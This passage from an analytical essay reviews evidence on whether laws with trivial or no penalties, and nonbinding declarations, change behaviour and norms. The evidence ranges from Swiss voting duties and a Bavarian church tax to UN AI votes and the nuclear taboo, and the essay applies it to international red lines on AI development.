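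Average contributions can also be a misleading guide to whether a red line would hold. In the groups that voted for the mild law, 58 per cent of students contributed everything, which helps a common fund because every contribution adds to it. But if a single breach causes the harm, everyone has to comply. If three players decide independently and each complies with a probability of 0.58, all three will comply only about 20 per cent of the time (0.58³).

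The experimenters could see every contribution, and McAdams and Nadler's students learned after each round what their opponent had done, whereas an AI developer can't easily see what a rival is training. But the students were anonymous, so neither complying nor cheating could affect their reputations. Reputation and esteem may matter a good deal to companies that know one another well, and these experiments were not designed to measure either.

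## Field evidence from laws with trivial or no penalties

Researchers who study real laws cannot control payoffs as they could in a laboratory, but they can observe people who live among neighbours and have often been subject to the same rule for decades. Since they cannot remove a penalty, they look for laws whose penalties seem too small to explain why people obey. They also need to rule out the possibility that lawmakers were following a change that had already happened.

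### Swiss cantons that dropped the duty to vote

For much of the twentieth century, five of Switzerland's 26 cantons (its federal states) fined citizens who did not vote. The most common fine was one franc, less than a dollar, and officials usually collected it through a yearly bill or added it to people's taxes. Four of the five cantons abolished the duty to vote between 1971 and 1985. *Is there an expressive function of Law?* (Funk, 2004) examined whether turnout then fell more than the loss of such a small fine could explain.

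Funk used turnout in the national parliamentary elections held every four years from 1951 to 1999. She compared the change in each canton that dropped the duty with the change over the same years in cantons that did not, because turnout was falling across the country and a simple before-and-after comparison would have exaggerated the effect of abolition. In a made-up example, if turnout falls from 80 to 60 per cent in a canton that abolishes the duty and from 65 to 60 per cent elsewhere, the estimated effect of abolition is a drop of 15 points, not 20. She also adjusted for population, age, education and unemployment.

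Abolition lowered turnout by about 10 percentage points if every canton counts equally, and by about 6 if larger cantons count for more, though the second estimate is only marginally significant. The averages conceal big differences between the cantons:

| Canton | Duty abolished | Fine (francs) | Estimated fall in turnout (points) | Fall after allowing for the canton's own trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
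| Aargau | 1971 | 2–4 | 17–18 | 14–15 |
| St Gallen | 1979 | 2–5 | 7–11 | under 1 |
| Thurgau | 1985 | 1 | 5–8 | 1–4 |
| Zurich | 1985 | 1, later 5–10 | 1–2 | a rise of 5–6 |

Deterrence is a poor explanation for this pattern. Zurich had the largest fine, so if fines had kept people voting, it should have lost the most voters, but it lost the fewest. Funk also looked at postal voting, which most cantons introduced during the period. Voting by post saved people a trip to the polling station, which is surely worth more than a franc, yet turnout hardly changed. The comparison is imperfect because postal voting also makes it harder for neighbours to see who has voted, which could have offset some of the benefit.

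A more serious problem is that behaviour may have changed before the law did. In St Gallen turnout dropped sharply before abolition, and in Zurich it had been falling faster than elsewhere, so lawmakers may have abolished a duty that citizens were already ignoring. Once Funk allowed for each canton's own trend, only Aargau still showed a clear fall. She warns that this test is severe, because the trends leave little variation in turnout to attribute to the law, but the evidence for an expressive effect still comes largely from that one canton.

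Aargau dropped the duty to vote in 1971, the year Switzerland gave women the vote in national elections. Funk's method removes any effect of women's suffrage that was the same everywhere, but it could fail to remove an extra effect in Aargau. Turnout there had been around 80 per cent, so it had further to fall as people without a habit of voting joined the electorate.

If the effect is real, the fine may still have contributed in ways that had little to do with money. Funk points out that the yearly bill reminded citizens of their duty, and that the officials who collected the fines knew who had not voted. Eight other cantons declared voting a duty but set no fine, which is much closer to a nonbinding prohibition. Funk did not focus on these cantons, because citizens there might have forgotten the duty existed.

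Her study also examines the end of an old rule. Aargau had required its citizens to vote since 1885, and abolition had the largest effect where most people were still obeying. This suggests that a law can help sustain a strong norm, but it is weaker evidence that a new declaration could create one.

### A church tax that nobody checked

A small tax in Bavaria comes closer to having no penalty. Protestants in one metropolitan area owe their local church between €5 and €100 a year, depending on income. The church writes to them each May, and they work out what they owe and transfer the money. The tax is legally binding, and the church may check members' incomes against state tax records, but it had never done so before the study. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2014) uses those records to compare what about 36,000 people owed with what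 they paid.

Of every 100 members who received the church's usual letter, about 73 paid nothing, 6 paid less than they owed, 12 paid exactly what they owed, and 9 paid more, which the church encourages and treats as a donation. So about a fifth of these members met their obligation without any enforcement.

Some of those who paid may have believed that the church was checking. To test this, the researchers sent a randomly chosen group a letter explaining that nobody verified members' incomes. The letter did not significantly change how many people evaded, so fear of getting caught explains little of the compliance. A few members may still have expected the church to start checking in later years.

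The many members who paid exactly what they owed are the best evidence that the law itself had an effect, because someone who simply wanted to support the parish would have no particular reason to stop at the amount in the tax schedule. The researchers' explanation is that some people feel a duty to do what the law requires. In the version published in 2016, Dwenger and colleagues are a little more cautious, writing that a significant fraction of the unenforced compliance "may be driven by" such a duty.

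The exact payments may also cluster because a stated amount saves people from having to choose a number. A charity that suggests a €25 gift will probably receive many gifts of €25. Separating the two explanations would require showing people the same amounts with and without the legal obligation. *Do norms on contribution behavior affect intrinsic motivation?* (2016) describes a similar experiment. The Catholic Church in Germany collects its levy as if it were a donation, although it is legally a tax, and the experimenters told randomly chosen members about its legal status. The effect of learning that the levy was a legal duty varied with members' motives for giving.

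A sense of duty also differs from the mechanisms that expressive theorists usually describe. Church members who pay because the law requires it do not need to learn anything about a danger or about other people's opinions. They are not protecting their image, since the church keeps payments private. Someone who obeys laws because they are laws may feel no obligation to follow a nonbinding declaration.

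The researchers also tested a letter that was shorter than the usual one, put the deadline and the amounts on the first page, and made the legal obligation more prominent. It reduced the ratio of evaders to people who paid exactly what they owed by about 29 per cent. Letters announcing that the church would check between a tenth and a half of all members reduced the ratio by about a further 24 per cent, compared with a letter that announced no checks. Stating the rule clearly thus had about as much effect as threatening to enforce it, although the shorter letter changed several things at once and some of its effect may have come from convenience.

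Messages without a legal element had less effect. Telling members that those who paid gave €31 on average made little difference, and neither did reminding them that the money supported their own parish. Rewards, such as the chance of public thanks in the local newspapers, led people who were already paying to give more and evaders to pay even less. Dwenger and colleagues suggest that a reward makes a tax look voluntary, which encourages donors and gives evaders an excuse not to pay.

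### Judgements on either side of a legal line

Turnout figures and tax payments show what people did, but not whether a law changed people's views of acceptable conduct. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), in *Law and Norms*, measured those views directly. They used the sharp lines that many laws draw through conduct that varies gradually. A shopkeeper in Britain may sell beer to someone aged 18 years and one month, but not to someone aged 17 years and 11 months. The two sales are almost equally harmful, so if people judge the second much more harshly, the law is probably the reason.

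The main experiment had 1,248 British participants, who read short stories about underage sex, selling alcohol to a teenager, bringing undeclared cash into the country, drink-driving and speeding. Each participant saw only one version of each story, with the conduct either just within or just over the legal limit. They rated the conduct on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate). Most had a chance of winning £30 if their answer matched the most common one, which gave them a reason to report what people in general thought.

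Ratings dropped by roughly 0.7 to 1.1 points at the legal limits for sex, alcohol and cash. These drops are larger than the difference between "somewhat appropriate" and "somewhat inappropriate", which was two thirds of a point on the four-answer scale. The drop was smaller for drink-driving, at 0.4 to 0.6, and ranged from 0.3 to 0.8 for speeding, where the estimate for students was not statistically significant. Participants thought that drivers could easily break the driving limits by accident and that the police would find it hard to measure a breach accurately. The law's effect was generally weaker among those who thought this.

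This design deals well with the possibility that opinion caused the law. People may have disapproved of selling alcohol to teenagers long before Parliament acted, but without the law they would be unlikely to judge a sale just before a buyer's eighteenth birthday differently from one just after it. The results also held up in the version that Lane and colleagues published in 2023, which covers 7,000 people in Britain, China and the United States. A later experiment by Goerges, Lane and colleagues, with about 4,000 participants, again found that laws affect norms, with little evidence that the effect depends on gender or race.

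The most relevant result for nonbinding prohibitions comes from a follow-up with 1,554 people, which added a second line to each story, close to the legal one but with no legal force. In the speeding story, a petition argued that driving at up to 75 miles an hour was appropriate and that anything faster was not. The researchers tested each of the five unofficial lines with two methods of measuring norms. In seven of the ten tests, the unofficial line made no significant difference, and in an eighth it shifted judgements in the wrong direction. A line suggested by customs officials had about a quarter of the effect of the legal one. Only a blood-alcohol limit proposed by a panel of scientists mattered as much as the law, and only under one of the two methods.

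That exception is a little encouraging for the Beijing statement, but the overall result is not. The test may have been unfair to the unofficial lines, because in each case a real law drew the line somewhere else. No law yet draws a different line on self-replicating AI.

The study separates the effect of a law from the effect of the harm it addresses, but it does not separate a law's message from its penalties, because all five laws carry real punishments. Lane and colleagues explain their results by the penalties and the criminal record that follow a conviction. In their account, someone who breaks the law despite these risks seems to care little about others, so observers think worse of them. In another follow-up, participants rated people who had gone just over the legal limit as less honest than those who had stayed just under it. If the explanation based on penalties is right, a legal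 limit that carried no penalty or criminal record might not affect judgements at all.

### Announcements and the news around them

In June 2015, the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples have a right to marry. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed 1,063 people in five waves. After the ruling, people's estimates of other Americans' support for same-sex marriage rose, but their own attitudes did not change. Penalties cannot explain this shift, because nobody risked punishment for disagreeing. The shift occurred among both liberals and conservatives, according to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017).

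This is close to the attitude signal that McAdams described. Before the decision, Tankard and Paluck ran a controlled experiment in which they told participants that a favourable ruling was likely, and this changed personal attitudes as well. The difference is a reason to be careful with experiments that describe an imagined law, since people may react more strongly to a researcher's description than to the event itself.

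The survey had no comparison group, because the ruling applied to the whole country at once. Americans also saw celebrations and heard politicians and companies praise the decision, and they may have learned more from this reaction than from the judges. People do not simply assume that a court speaks for the public. After the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, Americans came to think that more people supported abortion, probably because the news covered opponents of the ruling so heavily. The marriage ruling's effect also varied by state. Inverse reports that anti-gay bias rose afterwards in the 15 states that had not legalised same-sex marriage themselves.

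This difficulty is worse in studies of the COVID-19 pandemic. Roberto Galbiati and colleagues used the introduction of lockdown rules in the UK to measure how a new law affects perceived norms. Lane and colleagues object that such a law tends to arrive amid intense public debate, which makes it hard to be sure that the law caused any change that followed. The British government announced the lockdown in a televised address while deaths were rising, and gave police the power to fine people who broke the rules. Someone who began to disapprove of parties that week might have been responding to the law, the prospect of fines or the news from hospitals.

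The publicity around a law can account for much of its apparent effect. Alex Rees-Jones and Kyle Rozema found that the response to changes in American cigarette taxes depended partly on media coverage and lobbying while the laws were being made. A declaration also attracts publicity, and its supporters may not care whether the text or the coverage changes behaviour. But if the effect comes mostly from the coverage, it may fade when journalists lose interest, and a second declaration on the same subject may achieve less than the first.

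Enforcement is harder to rule out as an explanation for seat-belt use than for the other examples. According to Lane and colleagues, a 2011 study by Wittlin found that differences in penalties could not fully explain why seat-belt use varied between American states. When one state passed a seat-belt law, it also had an effect in neighbouring states, where it did not apply. That looks like an expressive effect, but some drivers cross state lines and could be fined there, and many people near a border hear the same safety campaigns. The laws also carried penalties, so Wittlin's finding does not show how many people would have buckled up without them.

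### What the successful cases share

The effects were clearest when people already accepted the lawmaker's authority. Aargau's voters were responding to their own canton, and the British participants who cared so much about a few weeks on either side of a birthday knew that Parliament had set the cutoff. They mostly ignored similar cutoffs proposed by a petition or a campaign group. The lawmaker's authority is the only shared feature that researchers deliberately varied, and even then the unofficial cutoffs also differed from the legal ones in having no penalties.

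The laws also dealt with familiar conduct, such as voting or selling beer, that people can easily recognise. The weaker and less consistent results for speeding and drink-driving suggest that even a well-known rule influences behaviour less when people suspect that a breach was accidental or that nobody can measure it reliably.

Finally, other people could often see who was complying. Swiss voters went to a polling station where they might meet their neighbours, and the officials who collected the fines knew who had stayed away. The Bavarian church tax is the exception. Payments were private, and about 80 per cent of members paid less than they owed. Visibility may not fully explain the difference, because the tax cost people up to €100 a year, whereas voting took only a little time.

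## Evidence that prohibitions can backfire

When the Bavarian church offered rewards for paying its tax, people who had been evading it paid even less. Prohibitions can backfire too. People may infer from a ban that few object to the conduct or that many engage in it. If the ban is too strict, violators may outnumber the people who would report them. A ban may also provoke people who resent interference, and people may treat a small fine as a price. Much of the evidence comes from rules with penalties, so only part of it applies to nonbinding declarations.

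### Bans that make a norm look weak

In the earlier example, the smoker assumed that legislatures ban what most people dislike, so she concluded from a ban that more people disliked smoke than she had thought. If she had assumed that legislatures act only when a habit is getting out of control, she might have concluded that smoking at the table was common.

The same inference could upset the game of restraint, in which a developer holds back if it thinks its rival is at least two thirds likely to do so. Suppose it believes that the industry is either careful, so that the rival holds back with probability 0.8, or reckless, so that the probability is 0.4. It is 75 per cent sure that the industry is careful, which puts the rival's chance of restraint at 0.7, and so it holds back. Governments then issue a nonbinding prohibition. The developer thinks they would do this with probability 0.3 if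 the industry were careful and 0.9 if it were reckless. The probability that the industry is careful falls to

(0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.5

The rival's chance of restraint is now 0.6, so the developer races. The prohibition has caused the behaviour it was meant to prevent, without changing any payoffs.

A close vote can weaken a norm in a similar way. Someone who assumed that nine in ten legislators shared her disapproval learns from a vote of 51 to 49 that they are divided. She may then be less willing to confront an offender, even though her side won.

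Sliwka (2007), in *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm and the Hidden Costs*, models this kind of inference in the workplace. Some employees are always selfish, some are always fair, and "conformists" are fair only if they believe that most of the employees with fixed attitudes are fair. The employer knows more about the mix of attitudes than any single employee does. If she introduces tight controls, conformists infer that she has seen a lot of shirking, and they become selfish too. She may therefore do better by trusting her staff, even if control would be profitable when everyone knew the mix.

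In van der Weele's *The Signalling Power of Sanctions in Collective Action Problems* (2007), the government faces a similar choice. It sets heavy penalties when it knows that many citizens are selfish, and conditional cooperators then trust one another less. Compliance does not fall, because the penalty is heavy enough to force everyone to cooperate. A nonbinding prohibition has no penalty to make up for the lost trust. But in both models, choosing control or a heavy penalty discourages people, while leniency encourages them. Companies could therefore take a declaration without penalties as a sign that governments trust them.

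In *Sanctions that Signal*, Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2011) tested the idea on 243 people in Siena. Two players each chose an effort between 110 and 170, and each earned tokens equal to the lower of the two efforts minus 85 per cent of their own. If both chose 170, each earned 25.5 tokens, but a player who chose 170 while the other chose 110 lost 34.5. Before a second round, some pairs learned that they would lose tokens for low effort. The researchers imposed this penalty in some sessions, while in others a third player who had seen the first-round efforts decided whether to impose it.

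The penalty raised effort when the researchers imposed it. When the third player chose it, people who had made a high effort in the first round took it as a sign that their partner had not. In the 2011 version of the study this cancelled the penalty's benefit for them, while the version of *Sanctions that signal* published in 2013 describes a significant reduction in that benefit. Yet the third players' decisions were little or no evidence of low effort. The lower effort in each pair averaged 135 where they chose the penalty and 138 where they did not, a difference that could easily be chance.

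The most relevant evidence on words alone comes from a national park in Arizona where visitors steal pieces of petrified wood. For *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (2006), Robert Cialdini and colleagues put marked pieces beside the paths and varied the signs. Visitors took nearly 8 per cent of the pieces when they read that many past visitors had removed wood, but under 2 per cent when they read a simple request not to. An AI declaration that begins by describing how many companies already cross a line could similarly encourage others to cross it.

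### Laws that are too strict for existing norms

Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, explain how a strict law can reduce both compliance and reporting. In their model, people like to behave like those around them, and the authorities rely partly on law-abiding people to report violators. If a law conflicts strongly with custom, many people break it. This leaves fewer law-abiding people to report violations, which makes breaking the law safer.

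A simplified example shows how compliance can collapse. Each factory has one neighbour, which reports any breach of the pollution limit, but only if it obeys the limit itself. The fine is $10 million. Under a moderate limit, the gain from cheating is spread evenly across factories, from zero to $8 million. If all the factories obey, none profits from cheating, because the fine exceeds the gain.

The government then adopts a much stricter limit, and the gain from cheating now ranges from zero to $20 million. Half the factories stand to gain more than $10 million, so they cheat. A neighbour now has only a 50% chance of being law-abiding, which cuts the expected fine to $5 million, and only a quarter of the factories still find it worthwhile to comply. The expected fine drops again, and the cycle repeats until hardly any factories comply. A factory that ignores the new limit has no reason to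 respect the old one, so pollution may end up higher than before.

Acemoglu and Jackson recommend tightening laws gradually. Because people adapt to one another's behaviour, a moderate limit lowers the normal level of the restricted behaviour, so people have to change less to meet the next limit. Their argument is theoretical, so it shows how a strict law can backfire but not how often this happens.

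The model suggests that an AI red line works badly if most developers have already crossed it. The Beijing statement, for example, rules out systems able to copy themselves. If several leading companies already had such systems, those best able to recognise a rival's breach would be reluctant to complain about it. A narrower ban on releasing these systems, or on letting them copy themselves, might leave more companies in compliance.

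### Resentment and backlash

Psychologists use the term *reactance* for the resistance people feel when someone restricts their freedom. In the early 1970s, Miami banned detergents containing phosphates. Michael Mazis and colleagues found that shoppers there rated the banned detergents more highly than shoppers in Tampa, who could still buy them.

The best-known evidence on a change in national law is *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (2019), by Eugene Ofosu and colleagues, which analysed about a million responses to online tests of bias over twelve years. Anti-gay bias was already declining, and it declined faster in states after they legalised same-sex marriage. But after the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 2015, bias rose in the 15 states that had not already done so. This suggests that people may resist a norm imposed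 by outsiders even if they would accept it from their own state.

This interpretation calls for caution because the respondents were volunteers and different people took the tests each year. In most of the other 35 states, courts, many of them federal, had introduced same-sex marriage rather than voters or legislators, so the comparison does not cleanly separate states that chose the change from states that had it imposed on them. The data ended in 2016, too soon to show whether the increase lasted.

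Other researchers have looked for a backlash and found none. In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, Benjamin Bishin and colleagues (2016) used experiments and surveys about gay rights and found no sign of one, even among groups that already disliked gay people. Tankard and Paluck surveyed the same people before and after the 2015 ruling and found no change in their personal attitudes. National support for same-sex marriage rose from 60 per cent in 2015 to 70 per cent in 2021 in Gallup's polls. There may have been a temporary reaction in some states, but it did not stop the national trend.

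Criticism from abroad can produce a similar reaction. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Rochelle Terman (2023) argues that governments often gain support at home by defying a foreign critic, especially a rival. An earlier study by Terman and Erik Voeten examined UN human rights reviews, in which states make recommendations to each other. States criticised their strategic partners less harshly, but were more likely to accept recommendations from them. However, accepting a recommendation is easy and does not show that a government changed its conduct.

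Jamie Gruffydd-Jones (2019) found in *Citizens and Condemnation* that American pressure over human rights could make Chinese citizens more satisfied with the situation in their country. A Chinese company might likewise lose little public support by ignoring an American demand for restraint. The same demand from Chinese scientists would be harder to dismiss, which is one advantage of the Beijing statement's mixed authorship.

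American officials have reacted defensively to the UN's work on AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the members of a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against (AP, 2026). The American representative said her government would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. But the Trump administration already wanted to speed up AI development, so her speech does not show that the panel made American policy less cautious.

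### Small fines that become prices

In *A Fine Is a Price*, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where staff had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for each child whose parents arrived more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled. The centres dropped the fine about three months later, but parents kept arriving late as often as they had under the fine.

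One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and now felt that they were paying for a service. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late. They might have feared that the centre would refuse to keep their child, and learned from the small fine that it would not. Galbiati and colleagues add that the study cannot rule out other explanations, including a direct effect of the fine on parents' preferences.

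The first explanation does not apply to a declaration without a fine, because such a declaration puts no price on a breach. The second might apply, because a developer that feared strict legislation could see a vague declaration and conclude that governments have nothing worse planned. The Haifa study does not test this, and the developer would be wrong if governments meant the declaration as a step towards a treaty. Drafters could discourage that conclusion by setting a date for deciding on binding rules.

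### The UN vote of November 2026

In late November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the UN press release's figure of 47 abstentions. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports 42, as Russian media generally did. As of 25 November, the full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

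EconoTimes reports that the draft endorses the UN as a forum where governments can discuss how civilian AI might help development, and that it backs the scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. According to Sputnik, the draft also calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and opposes letting a few states and companies monopolise it. The draft does not prohibit any kind of AI system or use, so the vote is only indirect evidence about support for prohibitions.

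Earlier votes were much less divided. The Assembly adopted two nonbinding resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024, and the United States led the first with China among its co-sponsors, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. In August 2025 the Assembly established the scientific panel, again by consensus. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said this "sends a strong signal to the world", the UN recorded. Someone who saw only the results go from consensus to 117–2 to 79–57 might conclude that agreement about governing AI was collapsing.

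The reasons governments gave for their votes suggest otherwise. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive discussions had taken place. Norway voted against the draft, although its prime minister had helped to launch the Call for Control two months earlier. The Russian news site Nakanune.ru reported that China, which had not signed the Call, voted for the draft. A government's vote on the Russian draft was therefore not a vote for or against limits on AI.

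Diplomats may still have learned something about whether states would agree on red lines. The organisers of the Global Call suggested a General Assembly resolution as one way to start negotiating them. If states cannot agree on a text that forbids nothing, they seem less likely to agree on one that contains prohibitions. But some states may have objected to Russia's sponsorship or to particular wording, in which case a different group of sponsors could win more support.

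A divided vote may also reveal agreement on a narrower point. The 2005 declaration on human cloning, which campaigners count as a success, passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Britain and China voted against it because they wanted to allow the cloning of embryos for research, but both opposed cloning a human being. The declaration didn't settle the dispute over research, but the debate helped to show that almost everyone rejected cloning a human being. A failed AI resolution could also reveal where governments agree if they explained which parts they objected to. Their votes alone would show little beyond the size of the split.

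### What other states learn from an absence

The United States and China are absent from both the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration. How much other governments should infer from this depends on why they think the two countries stayed away.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the United States would accept a firm limit on self-replicating AI. It assumes that the United States would have a 60 per cent chance of signing a declaration if it were willing to accept the limit, and would never sign if it were not. If the United States does not sign, the government's estimate falls from 30 to about 15 per cent. If the government instead thinks that even a willing United States would have only a 10 per cent chance of signing, because American officials distrust international bodies, its estimate falls only to 28 per cent.

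The second assumption is probably more accurate for texts that give the UN a role, because American officials have openly objected to that role. The two powers have also discussed human control of AI with each other. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that they would reject every limit.

A government that restrains its own developers needs some confidence that American and Chinese companies will hold back too, and a declaration that neither the United States nor China has signed provides little. Canada, for example, has AI companies of its own and signed the Call for Control, but it may still wait for the United States and China to act before imposing a burdensome limit. More signatures from countries without frontier developers would do little to shorten that wait.

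## The histories of nuclear and chemical weapons restraint

Governments give up little by voting for or against a text on AI, so their votes are a poor guide to what they would do under pressure. Wars are better evidence when a government had something to gain from a forbidden act and left records of why it held back. Since 1945 the United States has fought several enemies that had no nuclear weapons, and historians can now read much of what American officials said to one another about using the bomb.

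No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although governments built about 125,000 warheads in the first seven decades of the nuclear age. Armies have used poison gas more often, but much less than they could have. Some scholars attribute both records to a *taboo*, a prohibition so settled that people hardly consider the forbidden act. Others think governments feared retaliation or had little use for the weapons.

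### How private papers can test a norm

Historians who use *process-tracing* study minutes, memos and diaries to find out which considerations influenced a decision. To conclude that a norm mattered, they need evidence that officials raised it in private and that they held back when the forbidden act looked useful. They need both because an official may cite a norm to justify a decision made for other reasons, and a government may hold back because it has too few weapons.

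Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, set out in advance what the records should contain under each explanation. If only material considerations mattered, they should be mostly about escalation, targets and costs, with nothing about right and wrong. If a norm mattered, they should also contain what she calls "taboo talk". This can be instrumental, as when an official warns that allies would be outraged, or substantive, as when an official says that Americans simply don't do such things. She also asked which officials had to justify themselves, those who wanted to use the bomb or those who didn't.

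She compared four wars in which the United States could have used nuclear weapons without much fear of a nuclear reply. Her most convincing evidence comes from officials who resented the norm. They had no obvious reason to invent the moral scruples they complained about in others, whereas retired statesmen may exaggerate their own scruples in their memoirs.

### Four American wars

In 1945 the few officials who doubted that the United States should use the atomic bomb had to make the case against it. American aircraft had already burned most of Japan's large cities, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the atomic bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive. Afterwards, 80 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings.

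Five years later, Chinese troops entered the Korean War and threatened to defeat the American-led forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the top American military officers, had practical objections to using the bomb. They had few bombs and wanted to keep them for Europe, they saw few good targets, and they feared that an indecisive attack would make the weapon less frightening elsewhere. But a State Department official warned in November 1950 that the world would react differently to an atomic attack even if it did no more damage than an ordinary one, because the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster". When President Truman let slip at a press conference that the United States was considering using it, the British prime minister hurried to Washington.

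President Eisenhower had far more nuclear weapons and fewer qualms about using them. He told his advisers in 1953 that they were "simply another weapon in our arsenal". He also agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" on using them had to be destroyed. At the same meeting, Dulles admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". The government kept those words secret until December 1996, so Dulles was not saying this to impress the public.

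The norm might still have failed. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks collapsed. The Chinese accepted terms a few weeks later, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan. Tannenwald reasonably concludes that the emerging taboo prevented a casual decision to use the bomb and allowed time for other things to happen.

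Vietnam is a harder test because the United States lost that war without using its nuclear weapons. A White House memo of 1967 listed seven ways to speed up progress. The last was to use small nuclear weapons to turn part of North Vietnam into a wasteland, which the memo described as "virtually unthinkable". In early 1968, with American marines under siege at Khe Sanh, the commander in Vietnam set up a secret group to study nuclear options, but Washington shut it down for fear of a leak. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of those years, later insisted that he and his colleagues had thought using the bomb was wrong and had not been worrying about world opinion.

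In 1969 President Nixon's staff drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests against the war. Tannenwald thinks he would probably have used small nuclear weapons if he could have done so secretly. If so, other people's beliefs restrained him, which is how the esteem theories say a norm can constrain someone who does not share it.

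By the 1991 Gulf War, US officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons. President Bush decided in December 1990 that he would not retaliate with them even if Iraq used chemical weapons. When the defence secretary asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell replied, "Let's not even think about nukes." The White House chief of staff reportedly said "we just don't do things like that" when asked about small nuclear weapons.

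### Fear, military use and precedent

The simplest rival explanation is *deterrence*, which means preventing an attack by threatening an unacceptable response. It accounts well for US and Soviet restraint towards each other from the late 1950s. Tannenwald chose her four wars to exclude it, but could not do so completely. In 1965 a senior official, George Ball, warned President Johnson that using nuclear weapons against China would create almost irresistible pressure for the Soviet Union to join in. But McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese warheads had played very little part in the decision not to use the bomb in Vietnam.

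Generals may also have avoided using nuclear weapons because the weapons had little military value. Tannenwald thinks that the Iraqi desert suited small nuclear weapons, but Powell's staff found in a study that damaging a single dispersed armoured division would take a considerable number of them. Powell wrote in his memoirs that the study confirmed any doubts he had about whether such weapons were practical. Four scientists who advised the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage in Vietnam, and that American bases would be more exposed than the enemy if both sides had them.

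Tannenwald answers that military usefulness partly depends on the norm. In 1951 researchers working with the army in Korea found plenty of targets, but hardly any troops had trained to attack them with nuclear weapons. She traces this lack of training in part to Truman's dislike of treating the bomb as an ordinary weapon. Later presidents paid for better conventional forces, partly because they did not expect to use nuclear ones. Her argument is plausible, but if any shortage of targets, training or bombs can count as a hidden effect of the norm, no practical obstacle can count against her argument. Eric Posner's complaint that models of social norms seemed able to explain too much also applies here. The evidence from 1953 is less open to this objection because Eisenhower had the bombs, thought they would be cheaper than conventional weapons, and still treated the taboo as an obstacle.

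The political scientist T. V. Paul calls the pattern a *tradition* of non-use. He argues that governments hold back largely because breaking a long run of restraint would damage their reputation and set a precedent that others might follow. A tradition is weaker than a taboo, since a government may plan to break it and might do so in an emergency. This is consistent with nuclear-armed states still writing plans for using their weapons. The two accounts differ on what a country would do if only nuclear weapons could prevent a disaster, but no nuclear power has yet been in that position. Tannenwald herself says that the prohibition was not a true taboo in its early years and was still not fully robust in the 1990s.

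### What the public says it would accept

If the taboo were deeply rooted among ordinary Americans, they should reject nuclear use even when it has military advantages. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this with a story about a terrorist laboratory in Syria that the United States could destroy with conventional or nuclear weapons. When both had the same chance of success, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. Most of those who chose conventional weapons worried about setting a dangerous precedent and did not morally oppose nuclear use, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011). Their reasoning is closer to Paul's tradition than to a taboo.

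In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a harsher version of the experiment, modelled on Truman's decision to bomb Japan. Respondents chose between continuing a ground war with Iran, which would kill another 20,000 Americans, and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end it. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent when it would kill two million.

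Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, put the same scenario to 2,957 Americans in 2024, varying the number of soldiers who would die if the ground war continued:

| Expected American deaths | Preferred a strike killing 100,000 civilians | Preferred a strike killing 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

More than a fifth of respondents favoured a nuclear strike to save 100 soldiers. Slovic and colleagues argue that if support rises with the number of soldiers a strike would save, the norm against using nuclear weapons first is too weak to be called a taboo. Support also depended on the alternatives. Overall support for using nuclear weapons rose when people who had first considered only a larger strike could also choose a smaller one. The smaller strike seems to have looked acceptable compared with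 the larger one.

Other researchers have qualified these findings. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the conventional-bombing part of the Iran study and concluded in 2020 that Americans cared more about the rule against attacking civilians than the original suggested. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that fictitious scenarios remove the real political stakes. The scenarios also present a nuclear strike favourably. Slovic and colleagues told most participants that a strike would reduce further American deaths to zero, whereas the Joint Chiefs in 1950 doubted that one would be decisive. In addition, American leaders in the story are already considering a nuclear attack, which a taboo is supposed to stop them from doing.

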